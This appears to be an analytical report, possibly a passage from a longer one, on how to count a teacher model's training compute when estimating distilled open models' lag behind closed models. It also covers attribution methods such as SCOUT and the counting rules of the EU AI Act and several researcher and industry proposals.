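Both writers may also underrate how much of the reinforcement learning a student can skip. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, by Redwood Research, a safety research group, states that distilling abilities a model learned by reinforcement learning is "much, much cheaper" than the reinforcement learning itself. The R1 family supports this on a modest scale, as its 32-billion-parameter student beat Qwen2.5-32B-Zero after much less further training. A developer that starts from a teacher's answers and then does its own reinforcement learning could save a lot of compute early on and none later. No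 public data show how the saving divides between these stages for the coding agents of 2026.

A teacher can help with reinforcement learning even when the student makes its own attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which supplied the reward signal. Anthropic also believes that distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. If so, they are using a rival's model to help build the environments that Nathan Lambert considers decisive.

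He dismissed DeepSeek's use of Claude as too small to matter, but the number of tokens alone doesn't show that. At his rate of tokens per exchange, 150,000 exchanges contain up to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to turn base models into the R1 students. A better argument for his conclusion is that DeepSeek's models could already reason by 2026, so they had less to gain from such data than a base model would.

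A teacher model may replace paid human experts rather than compute. The Zyphra researcher says that US companies pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Chinese developers use models instead because they are far cheaper and give much of the same quality. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also attributes distillation to a shortage of data, and expects developers inside large technology companies to need it less because their parent companies have their own data. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, itself a large technology company, fits that expectation poorly. Still, if the alternative to a teacher is a few thousand paid experts, a developer without a teacher faces a larger bill and a delay, and a count in FLOP would include neither.

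More recently, Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model, which may not be among the most advanced. An analyst counting the teacher's FLOP who assumes that an open model learned from the largest closed model of its day could therefore overstate the open model's cumulative FLOP many times over. MiniMax, however, seems to have wanted the newest teacher. Anthropic reports that when a new Claude model came out during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

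Trends in the lag aren't enough to tell which of these views is right. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras and find that, in each era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first leading closed model. Distillation could have caused that, but so could cheaper environments or faster copying of published methods.

### From a saving to months

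Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he had seen no good quantitative analysis of how much distillation contributes. In July, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) still urged policymakers to ask that question before adopting new restrictions. The November dispute over whether distillation is the "main reason" or "one factor" included no measurement that could settle it.

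An analyst can still convert an assumed compute saving into months of lag. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a twofold saving, near the top of what the Apple experiments suggested, equals 5.2 months of lag. A fivefold saving, a generous reading of "several", equals 12 months. Across the 90% interval for the growth rate, the range widens to between 4.6 and 13.9 months.

Kimi K2.5 is a useful example because both Anthropic and the US agencies accuse its developer, Moonshot, of distillation. Its own-run count puts it 18 months behind GPT-5. Multiplying its compute by two to five to get a replacement count puts it 6 to 13 months behind. Kimi K2.5 was released just under six months after GPT-5 with about the same scores, which is close to the low end of that range.

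The two-to-five range is an assumption, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. Nobody has measured how much compute any teacher saved Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI's evidence mixes savings in tokens, parameters and pretraining compute, and most of it comes from much smaller models. The true saving for Kimi K2.5 could be less than twofold, so 5 months isn't a minimum.

If the speculative GPT-5 figure is off by a factor of two, the result would move by as much as the whole low-end correction. An analyst who subtracts 12 months for distillation and then more for algorithmic progress would probably count some of the improvement twice, because Olmo 3's sixfold saving already includes both.

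The Zyphra researcher recalls OpenAI emphasizing that it used synthetic data to pretrain GPT-5, and suspects that the data came from OpenAI's own earlier models. The calculation above adjusts Kimi K2.5's compute but not GPT-5's, so it probably overcorrects.

The range is best used as a sensitivity check next to the own-run lag. If shrinking the lag by 5 to 12 months changes a conclusion about open models, the compute data can't support that conclusion yet.

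### Public tests and held-out tests

All these estimates rely on the student's test scores, but critics often object that distilled models do better on well-known tests than in real use. The White House made this objection in its April memorandum, describing distilled models as comparable to the originals only on "select benchmarks". If that's right, replacement counts are too high, because they include abilities that the student shows only on tests.

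Private tests, whose questions developers can't see, give the objection some support. The analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier found open models about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. Frontier compute grows by a factor of about 1.7 in four months. If an analyst matched a student on public tests and found a twofold saving, equal to about five months of growth, correcting for the four-month difference would leave about one month.

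Nathan Lambert reports that open models are very far behind on two unusual tests, WeirdML (novel machine-learning coding problems) and ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles). He also finds that they handle long tasks less well than closed models do. He suspects that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than US developers do, because they want to appear close behind. But he considers their models strong and calls it naive to think that overfitting explains their results.

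Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored it on the tests they had chosen. They preferred it partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

None of this shows that distillation is the cause. Cloutier and colleagues note that any developer can raise a public score without a teacher, by building reinforcement learning environments that closely resemble the test. Private tests also have a bias. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and an unnoticed hosting fault can lower the score.

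A distilled model may sometimes surpass its teacher. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) thinks the White House's description was accurate a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example. Nathan Lambert also thinks it is unlikely but possible for a distilled model to pass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of its larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of that lead to careful distillation from Opus.

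### Identifying a teacher

When a developer doesn't disclose its teacher models, investigators can look for signs of them in the model's output. The simplest method compares word frequencies. An analyst finds the words and phrases that each of many models uses unusually often, then arranges the models into a family tree by how much those words and phrases overlap. Epoch AI notes that one such tree could suggest that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on text from DeepSeek's.

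Word choice depends heavily on the topic, so researchers have turned to grammar. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from five open models, one teacher per student, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Neither the overall similarity between the texts nor the predictability of the student's text under each teacher worked much better than chance.

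Replacing each word with its part of speech worked better. For example, "the old dog slept" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. A simple classifier learned to identify the teacher from which of the 50 most common four-word patterns appeared in a text. Across seven datasets, it was right roughly 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On one dataset, ordinary word sequences worked slightly better.

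The method has two serious limits for investigating a commercial model. It always picks one of the candidates, even when the real teacher isn't among them. The students also had no further training after distillation, whereas a company would normally use reinforcement learning before release.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, addressed both limits with a method called SCOUT, which needs only text from the model under investigation and from the possible teachers. It works as follows:

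1. Give the same questions to the model and to every candidate teacher.
2. Convert each answer into counts of part-of-speech patterns three to five words long, and average each candidate's counts into a profile.
3. Discard the 15% of patterns whose use varies least between candidates.
4. Measure how far the model's answers are from each profile.
5. Compare that distance with how far the other candidates' answers are from the same profile, so that a candidate with a bland, generally similar style gains no advantage.
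6. Choose the candidate with the closest match, or abstain if the runner-up is almost as close.

SCOUT was tested on 12 public models that other groups had built by further training two of the R1 students. Given ten candidates, it picked R1 for all 12 models on each of four sets of questions, two in mathematics and two in conversation. It also correctly did not pick R1 for the two base models from before distillation. The 2025 classifier got 9 of the 12 right in mathematics and only 1 in conversation. With five questions, SCOUT identified between 10 and 12 of the models on average.

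In a separate test of abstention, Jang and colleagues trained 38 small students and examined them straight after distillation. With the true teacher among four candidates, SCOUT identified it for 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students. When they removed the true teacher, SCOUT abstained for every student. When they set the abstention threshold without data from the teacher in question, correct decisions in mathematics fell from 74 to 58 out of 76, though SCOUT still never named a wrong teacher when the true one was absent.

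No test covered the case that matters most in the current dispute, a model with extensive further training whose real teacher may be missing from the list of candidates. Accuracy fell sharply when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher, so SCOUT might not reliably tell successive versions of Claude apart. Further fine-tuning could also hide an earlier teacher completely. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't prove that a developer never used one.

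A positive result doesn't prove deliberate distillation either, since a model can pick up another model's style from web pages. And when a developer uses a closed model only to grade answers or write tasks, these methods may find little trace of it.

Even if we knew for certain which model was the teacher, we wouldn't know how much it contributed. SCOUT measures how strongly a model's grammar resembles its teacher's, which need not correspond to what the model learned. On one set of mathematics questions, R1's signature was stronger in 7 of the 12 further-trained models than in the students they came from, although only 2 of the 12 had been trained on any more of R1's text. Dream-7B had learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its writing became more like both. This shows that both teachers influenced it, but it gives no basis for dividing the credit between them, so we can't use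 it to set the fraction f in a shared count.

Some researchers are trying to trace abilities instead of style. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* (ICLR 2026) examines whether a distilled model still behaves like its teacher on unfamiliar problems or falls back on its earlier habits. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) finds that distilled models use logical connectors and human-like expressions much more often than models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and links this to more flexible reasoning. Results like these could eventually explain what a teacher passes on, but converting that into FLOP would still require models trained without the teacher.

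### Teachers inside the same company

Disputes about who taught whom disappear when one company trains both models, but the compute can stay just as obscure. Meta's codistillation of Llama 4 is the clearest case. Because the smaller model trained alongside the larger one on as much data, D is the same for both in the 6 × N × D rule and cancels out:

teacher's compute ÷ student's compute = teacher's active parameters ÷ student's active parameters

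In codistillation with a teacher ten times the student's size, the cumulative count is 11 times the own-run count, a difference of 18 months. Scoring the text for the student adds little compute, because the teacher already predicts every token in its own training. Codistillation produces one of the largest gaps between the two counts, and an outsider who knows both models' sizes can calculate the ratio without knowing how many tokens Meta used.

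An outsider who doesn't know the teacher's size can't calculate its compute. Meta knows every figure in the calculation, but releasing a student doesn't oblige a company to release the teacher or publish its details. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the open release of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which had served as a teacher to a smaller one. Closed developers keep some models entirely for internal use, as sources of training data, so outsiders don't even know how many teachers these developers' students had.

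## Attribution rules proposed by researchers and industry

Most people who have written rules for counting a teacher's compute had regulation in mind. Several laws and proposals give developers extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting incidents, when training compute exceeds a threshold. Distillation makes it easier to stay under the threshold. If it is 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10²⁵, keep it private, and sell a student whose own training run took 2 × 10²⁴. A counting rule that suits an official deciding whether the student exceeds the threshold can mislead an analyst estimating its lag, and vice versa.

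### Everything the developer spent

Casper and colleagues call this problem the "distillation loophole". To close it, they would count all the compute a developer spends on the way to a model, whether or not it touched the final weights. Their seven principles include one that asks regulators to set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and one that asks them to update the rules regularly. The others amount to a procedure:

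1. Add up everything the developer computed for the project, including preparing data, training teachers and abandoned runs.
2. Leave out the compute behind open resources that the developer got for free.
3. Put back any open resource that the developer itself released shortly before starting the new model, for example within six months.
4. Estimate the compute behind anything the developer bought, such as answers from a closed model.
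5. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
6. File an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption.

The rules exempt open resources because records of how they were made are often unreliable, and because anyone can already reach that level of ability without effort. Step 3 stops a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it with a compute count of zero. Companies in a formal partnership count as one developer, so they can't lower the count by splitting the work.

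The weakness is that the count depends heavily on how the developer got the teacher. In the earlier example, the developer spent 6 × 10²³ FLOP on the student's base model, and the student learned from 4 billion tokens written by a teacher that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second row uses the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

| How the developer got the answers | Count (FLOP) | Months above own-run |
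|---|---|---|
| Trained the teacher itself | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Bought them from a closed teacher's owner | 6.6 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| Ran another company's open teacher | 6.0 × 10²³ | 0 |

The teacher, the answers and the student are identical in all three rows.

The R1 family gives equally odd results. DeepSeek trained R1 itself, so all of R1's compute counts toward each student. It downloaded the students' base models from Alibaba and Meta, so the base models' compute isn't counted. All six students therefore have a count of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although one solved 29% of the AIME problems and another 73%. If a university had downloaded R1 and made the same six students, each would have a count less than 1% as large.

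Developers could also avoid counting a public teacher's compute by waiting to train the student. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so with a six-month limit, a student DeepSeek trained from R1 would have R1's full compute total added to its own if training began that spring, but none of it if training began that autumn. A private teacher never becomes exempt.

When one developer trains several student models from the same teacher, the teacher's compute is included in every student's total. This isn't a problem when a regulator judges each model separately, but adding the totals together counts the teacher's compute more than once. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of related models instead, which would remove the repetition, but they don't work out how.

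The rule also requires data that outsiders rarely have. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a process that includes running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. A regulator can demand records of this work, but an analyst estimating a lag usually can't. A total that includes it also isn't comparable with published figures for other models.

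The rule would probably move lag estimates in the wrong direction. Closed developers mostly use teachers they trained themselves, so their compute totals would rise sharply, while the total of an open developer that bought a closed model's answers would hardly change. The compute-based lag would therefore grow, even though buying the answers had helped the open developer catch up in ability.

### What the student's own training depended on

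Erben and colleagues would count any computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameters, including the pretraining of a base model. For unclear cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs made specifically for this model, which depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the compute counts.

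Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from the move took about 10¹¹, about 500 times less. The moves were useful mainly to the program as it was at that moment, so the search counts toward its training compute. A teacher's saved answers can train any number of models at any time, so they treat them like a collection of human writing, whose production nobody counts.

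The proposal also exempts steps that together take less than 20% of the total compute from detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for it. The 20% figure comes from the 1.4-fold average difference between hardware-based and 6 × N × D estimates. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the error to about 18%, which is rounded up to 20%. Leaving out 20% of a model's compute changes its lag by less than two months.

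This rule covers on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student has just written. Erben and colleagues don't discuss it by name, but the answer to the second question is yes because the scores depend on the student's current state and would be of little use to another model. The rule doesn't cover training on stored text from the same teacher, because the answer to both questions is no.

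The distinction between scoring and writing text has little to do with how much the student learns or how much compute the teacher uses. A teacher uses about as much compute to score a text as to write it, but only the scoring counts. The R1 students show how much ability stored text can transfer.

The compute that trained the teacher counts in neither case. When a teacher is frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change while the student learns, Erben and colleagues count only the compute for running it, which is usually below the 20% threshold. In the earlier example, where the base model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the teacher would have to score about 800 billion tokens to reach 20% of the total. That is nearly 200 times the size of the R1 students' training set. So for most released students, the rule gives the own-run count.

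| What the teacher supplies | Teacher compute that counts |
|---|---|
| Answers saved as text | None |
| Ratings of a saved batch of answers | None |
| Probabilities for existing text | Running the teacher, although the two questions suggest none |
| Scores for text the student writes during training | Running the teacher |
| Training signals from a model that is also learning from the student | Running and training the teacher |

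The second row comes from Erben and colleagues' analysis of Tülu 405B, an open model from Ai2. Its developers collected answers from several models, including Tülu, had a strong model rate them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues treat all the answers and ratings as reusable data, even the answers Tülu wrote. But they count the compute used to calculate the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu assigned to those answers. This calculation and the training together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining.

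In the third row, the classification conflicts with the questions. Erben and colleagues count distillation from a teacher's probabilities because they consider the signals tailored to the student and hard to reuse. But a teacher's probabilities for ordinary web text don't depend on the student. Panferov and colleagues saved such probabilities for 1.7 trillion tokens and trained three students on them. Training the smallest student took 0.2 × 10²² FLOP, and computing the teacher's probabilities took 1.4 × 10²². Including the teacher's compute raises that student's total eightfold, equivalent to 15 months of frontier growth.

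Meta's codistillation of Llama 4 doesn't fit any row. The teacher was still training, so it wasn't frozen, but it didn't need to learn from the student. Suppose the teacher is ten times the student's size. If none of the teacher's compute counts, the student's total is the compute of its own training run. Counting only the teacher's predictions makes the total 4.3 times as large, which equals 11 months of growth. Counting all of the teacher's training makes it 11 times as large, or 18 months of growth.

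When a model is made by merging others that share a base, Erben and colleagues count the base once and add each model's separate training. Applying the same principle to V3 and R1 counts V3-Base once, which gives the earlier total. Erben and colleagues' other default is to count only the largest of several models combined into one. They admit that a developer could exploit this by adding many slightly smaller models to a large one, but they know of no sign that anyone does.

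The rule handles missing data and double counting well. A developer can apply most of it using its own logs, and a teacher's training compute appears only in the teacher's own total, never in a student's. But the rule is vulnerable to gaming, because a developer near a threshold can replace live scoring with stored answers. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition encourages designs that comply technically while avoiding its purpose.

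Their measurement guidance lists the attribution of distillation as an open challenge, because a student may learn from a teacher's internal signals as well as its text. They had already concluded that nobody can convert a gain in data quality into a share of the teacher's FLOP. They also acknowledge that the EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which conflicts with their advice to exclude it.

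One reason they give for the exclusion is fairness, since they don't want the measurement to treat companies that generate synthetic data themselves differently from companies that get it from outside. Casper and colleagues' rule does treat them differently, as the 17-month gap between the first two rows of its table shows.

### Models that perform too well for their compute

A rule based on declared compute can miss a teacher model, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also compare a model's test performance with the performance its declared compute normally produces, and investigate models that do unusually well. This check doesn't depend on the developer disclosing that it used a teacher.

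It would pick out R1's smallest student, which beat Llama 3.1 405B on the MATH benchmark. But under the same study's counting rule, DeepSeek could truthfully declare 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP for that model and leave out the teacher's compute. The investigation would find the reason for the high score but no error in the declaration. It would be useful for bringing the model to the attention of the regulator, who could then judge the model on its abilities.

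Ordinary differences between developers, such as the more than sevenfold difference between GPT-5 and Grok 4, make smaller savings hard to spot. A trigger loose enough to avoid flagging GPT-5 would miss a student model that needed two to five times less compute because of its teacher, the range assumed for Kimi K2.5, while one tight enough to catch that student would also flag developers who simply train efficiently. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute predicts average performance over many tests much better than the result on any one, so the check needs a broad set of tests. They also note that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on tests.

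Their second check compares the two estimates of compute. If a developer ran its teacher on its own chips during the student's training, the hardware logs would include that work and the 6 × N × D estimate would not. They treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which is too loose a threshold to catch most teachers. A teacher ten times the student's size that scored every token of the student's training text would raise the hardware figure only 4.3-fold, and a teacher used through a commercial interface wouldn't appear in the logs at all.

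### Counting by model, and by pretraining alone

The main AI companies published their own guidance, *Measuring Training Compute*, in 2024 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It recommends counting every operation equally whatever its numerical precision, and leaving out both discarded branches and calculations repeated only to save memory. It allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, it says the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

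The guidance does not mention teachers, distillation or synthetic data, but it implies that a teacher's compute is left out of the student's total. Parts count as a single model only if they were at least partly trained together. The Forum's example is a chat model and a safety filter, which have separate compute totals even if a company sells them together. A frozen teacher is also trained separately, and the customer never uses it.

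The Forum ignores discarded branches because no information from them is explicitly in the final model. That reasoning fits a teacher model poorly, because distillation is meant to put the teacher's information into the student. Casper and colleagues single out the Forum's guidance as allowing the distillation loophole.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a way to move capability from large, compute-intensive teachers to smaller students "with minimal performance loss". If so, the 2024 rule gives some models a compute total far below what their abilities suggest. Both the rule and this description suit the Forum's backers, who distil their own models and object when rivals distil those models.

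The Forum's method needs facts about only one model and never counts a teacher's training twice. Under its rule on variants, V3 and R1, which share a base, would normally produce a single report. But it is the easiest of these proposals to game, since a developer could hide even a live teacher by training it separately first.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, follow the Forum's method but count only pretraining. They give three reasons:

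- The evidence linking compute to performance comes from pretraining.
- Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% for the language models they knew of.
- Thousands of outside developers fine-tune published models, and remeasuring every version would be impractical.

They know that later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and would account for these by testing the model's abilities. Their rule therefore isn't meant to measure what a teacher adds.

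They also argue that compute is hard to game, because with a given design and training method a developer can't use less compute without making the model less capable. Distillation is an exception, as Orca's estimated tenfold gain from 2.5% more compute suggests, and counting only pretraining would leave out even that 2.5%.

Models can also be pretrained on teacher-written text. Microsoft's phi-4 trained largely on text that OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write, and generating it took about 25% of phi-4's pretraining compute budget, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Heim and Koessler's rule counts the compute for training phi-4 on that text but not for generating it. Erben and colleagues' rule does the same, even though 25% is above their threshold, because it excludes reusable data before applying the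 threshold. Leaving out the compute for generating the text shifts the lag by only about two months. Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case, so for most models this compute matters much less than the compute for training the teacher.

Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study. By then he and his co-authors favoured counting all training that changes the final model, partly because reasoning training had started to take a larger share of compute. They write that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

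### Lowering the threshold instead

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose two ways to handle a student whose own compute is below a threshold, neither of which divides the teacher's compute. The first is to regulate the student whenever its teacher was over the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher (an "incognito" teacher). The second is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the compute that distillation saves. They estimate the saving at up to about tenfold, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would become 10²⁴.

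The two methods give different results for the R1 family. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 10²⁵, so the first method covers none of its students. The second covers the students with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, whose own-run counts exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, but not the three smaller ones. That split matches their abilities quite well, since the three larger students scored about 70% or more on AIME and the others 55% or less.

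The second method approximates the replacement count by using the same multiplier for every student. The regulator only needs to know that a developer used a teacher, which is much easier to establish than the teacher's compute. The method also avoids double counting because it never adds the teacher's compute to the student's.

The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak. Pistillo and Villalobos support it with Orca's estimated gain and with several students that were much smaller than their teachers. But a student a tenth the size of its teacher is usually worse than its teacher, so its size doesn't show how much compute an equally good model would have needed. In the one comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. That is closer to the 1.5- to 2-fold saving in the Apple experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the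 available experiments weren't designed to measure these savings.

A fixed multiplier has a large effect on lags. Multiplying Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by ten gives 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model about one month behind GPT-5 in compute. Later models usually need less compute for a given score, so a multiplier of ten is probably too high.

Both methods also need a definition of a distilled model. It can't include every model trained on some model-written text from the web, because almost all recent models were. Requiring a minimum quantity of teacher text would fix this but encourage developers to stay just under it. In their advice on ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos set a minimum of 15% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the R1 students built on Qwen models took about 0.06%, so the same minimum would exempt them.

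### Conventions for measuring lags

No published convention for measuring lags appears to settle how to count a teacher's compute. The closest is the procedure behind Epoch AI's database of models, which many lag estimates rely on. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines a model's training compute as the compute used to pretrain it plus the compute used to pretrain any base model it builds on, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It has no entry for teachers. In the essay with Google DeepMind's staff, Epoch AI says its totals include pretraining and post-training, and confirms that they leave out other uses of compute, such as generating synthetic data.

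This convention is close to the own-run count and has the same advantages. It also gives a developer no reason to choose one form of distillation over another. However, it can overstate how far a distilled model lags. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute, but at today's growth rate for frontier compute, the convention would put it 26 months behind BERT.

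Epoch AI's essay argues that counting all the omitted compute wouldn't necessarily give a better measure, because researchers know little about how much each kind contributes to a model's ability. Some kinds are also hard to define. Moonshot, for instance, used models to write whole training environments for Kimi K2, including tasks, tools and grading criteria, and none of the proposals makes clear how to count the compute used to create them. In its analysis of how followers keep up, Epoch AI treats training on a leader's outputs as one of three ways to use compute more efficiently, so the gain counts as efficiency and the follower's compute total stays the same.

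When a developer publishes too little to estimate compute directly, Epoch AI may instead infer the database's figure from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the new model's score. For a model with a teacher, the result is a rough replacement count, since the score already reflects what the student learned from the teacher.

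If two developers make identical students and only one publishes its training details, that developer's model gets an own-run count, while the other gets something nearer the replacement count, which could be several times larger. Closed developers usually publish less, so this would tend to lengthen the measured lag. Epoch AI advises leaving inferred figures out of any analysis that relates compute to test scores, and it labels each estimate with its method so that users can filter out the inferred ones. An analyst who compares open and closed models should also leave out inferred figures, or at least check how much of the lag depends on them.

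## How laws and regulators count teacher compute

No law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois currently requires a developer to count a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total. The EU comes closest, because it counts some of the compute used to generate the student's training data. New York's legislature passed a rule for distilled models in 2025 and repealed it less than a year later.

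The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The three US states set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The EU's rule

The Act bases its threshold on the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says this covers activities meant to improve a model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Running a teacher to write training text is plainly synthetic data generation, but the recital is less clear on whether training the teacher also counts.

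The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer this in an annex. The general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Paragraphs 120 to 122 then apply it to particular cases:

| Compute | Does the provider have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Training existing weights that the new model starts from | Yes |
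| Generating training data that isn't public | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating training data that is public | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

The exemption for the parent model fits poorly with the general rule, since a teacher's training contributes to what its student can do. The Commission gives no reason for this exemption. It exempts public data because model-written text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

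The rule on discarded data addresses the earlier problem that the amount of text a teacher wrote can't be determined from a finished dataset. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But if a whole data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, that compute doesn't count. For the earlier student that learned from 4 billion tokens, keeping the best of every hundred answers would add about 13% to the count, or one month of frontier growth.

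Because public data is exempt, a provider can lower a model's compute count by publishing the generated text it was trained on, without changing the model. For example, generating text to train Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the model's pretraining budget. Microsoft would count that compute if the text is private, but not if it published the text.

The duty to count private data also covers text generated on another company's chips, so a developer that collected answers from a closed model would have to estimate the compute of a teacher whose size is secret. The amounts are usually small. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, writing 720 billion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That token count is the high estimate for the largest campaign Anthropic alleges. The Commission accepts estimates within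 30% of the true figure, so a provider could leave this compute out entirely and still comply.

The annex doesn't mention a teacher that scores text for the student. The general rule suggests counting the compute used for scoring. Treating the saved probabilities as private synthetic data would also suggest counting it. For the smallest Apertus student, whether the scoring is counted changes the total by a factor of eight.

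The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. Providers use the cumulative total described above to test a model against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which excludes all synthetic data generation. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if this narrower figure exceeds 10²³ FLOP.

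### A law firm's different reading

The law firm DLA Piper summarises the guidelines differently, writing that a distilled or quantised version of a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must take account of the compute behind the original. This is right for quantised models, which store the original's weights less precisely, because the compute behind those weights counts. For distilled models, it conflicts with paragraph 122, which exempts the original's training, and with the narrower definition that applies to the 10²³ test.

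DLA Piper may still be right about the practical result when a company distils its own model. Paragraph 23 of the guidelines starts a model's lifecycle at its large pretraining run and treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. A company that sells a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and then distils a smaller one from it might therefore owe the same duties for both, even if the teacher's compute is not added to the smaller model's total.

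The rules are harder to apply when the company never sells the teacher. In the earlier example, a private teacher was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its student's own run took 2 × 10²⁴. The student is well below the threshold under paragraph 122, but under paragraph 23 it might be part of the same model as its teacher, which is above the threshold. The exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to favour leaving out the teacher's compute. However, that phrase could refer only to a model that learns from an earlier version of itself. A student with its own large pretraining run might also count as a separate model from the start.

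The Commission has two other ways to regulate such a company. It treats a model as on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product sold to others, which might cover a private teacher model. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, whatever its compute.

### Whether the guidelines have changed

The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject 18 July 2026, which is probably an error because it is exactly a year later.

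The Act itself changed in 2026. Mayer Brown describes the amending regulation, which applies from 27 July, as an attempt to simplify the Act's implementation and reduce overlaps with other laws. These aims have little to do with counting compute. However, the Commission has said it will review the guidelines when practice or technology requires it, and that its list of exempt compute may change.

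The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission will enforce the Act, which matters more now that enforcement has begun, in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

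### Building on another company's model

Most of the R1 students combine one company's weights with teaching from another company's model. Section 3.2 of the guidelines covers the use of another company's weights. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

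For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the threshold is a third of the Qwen base's compute, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so by this test DeepSeek didn't become the student's provider. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have needed about 6 trillion tokens of training text, some 1,400 times the size of the dataset it used.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used far less compute than the lower figure.

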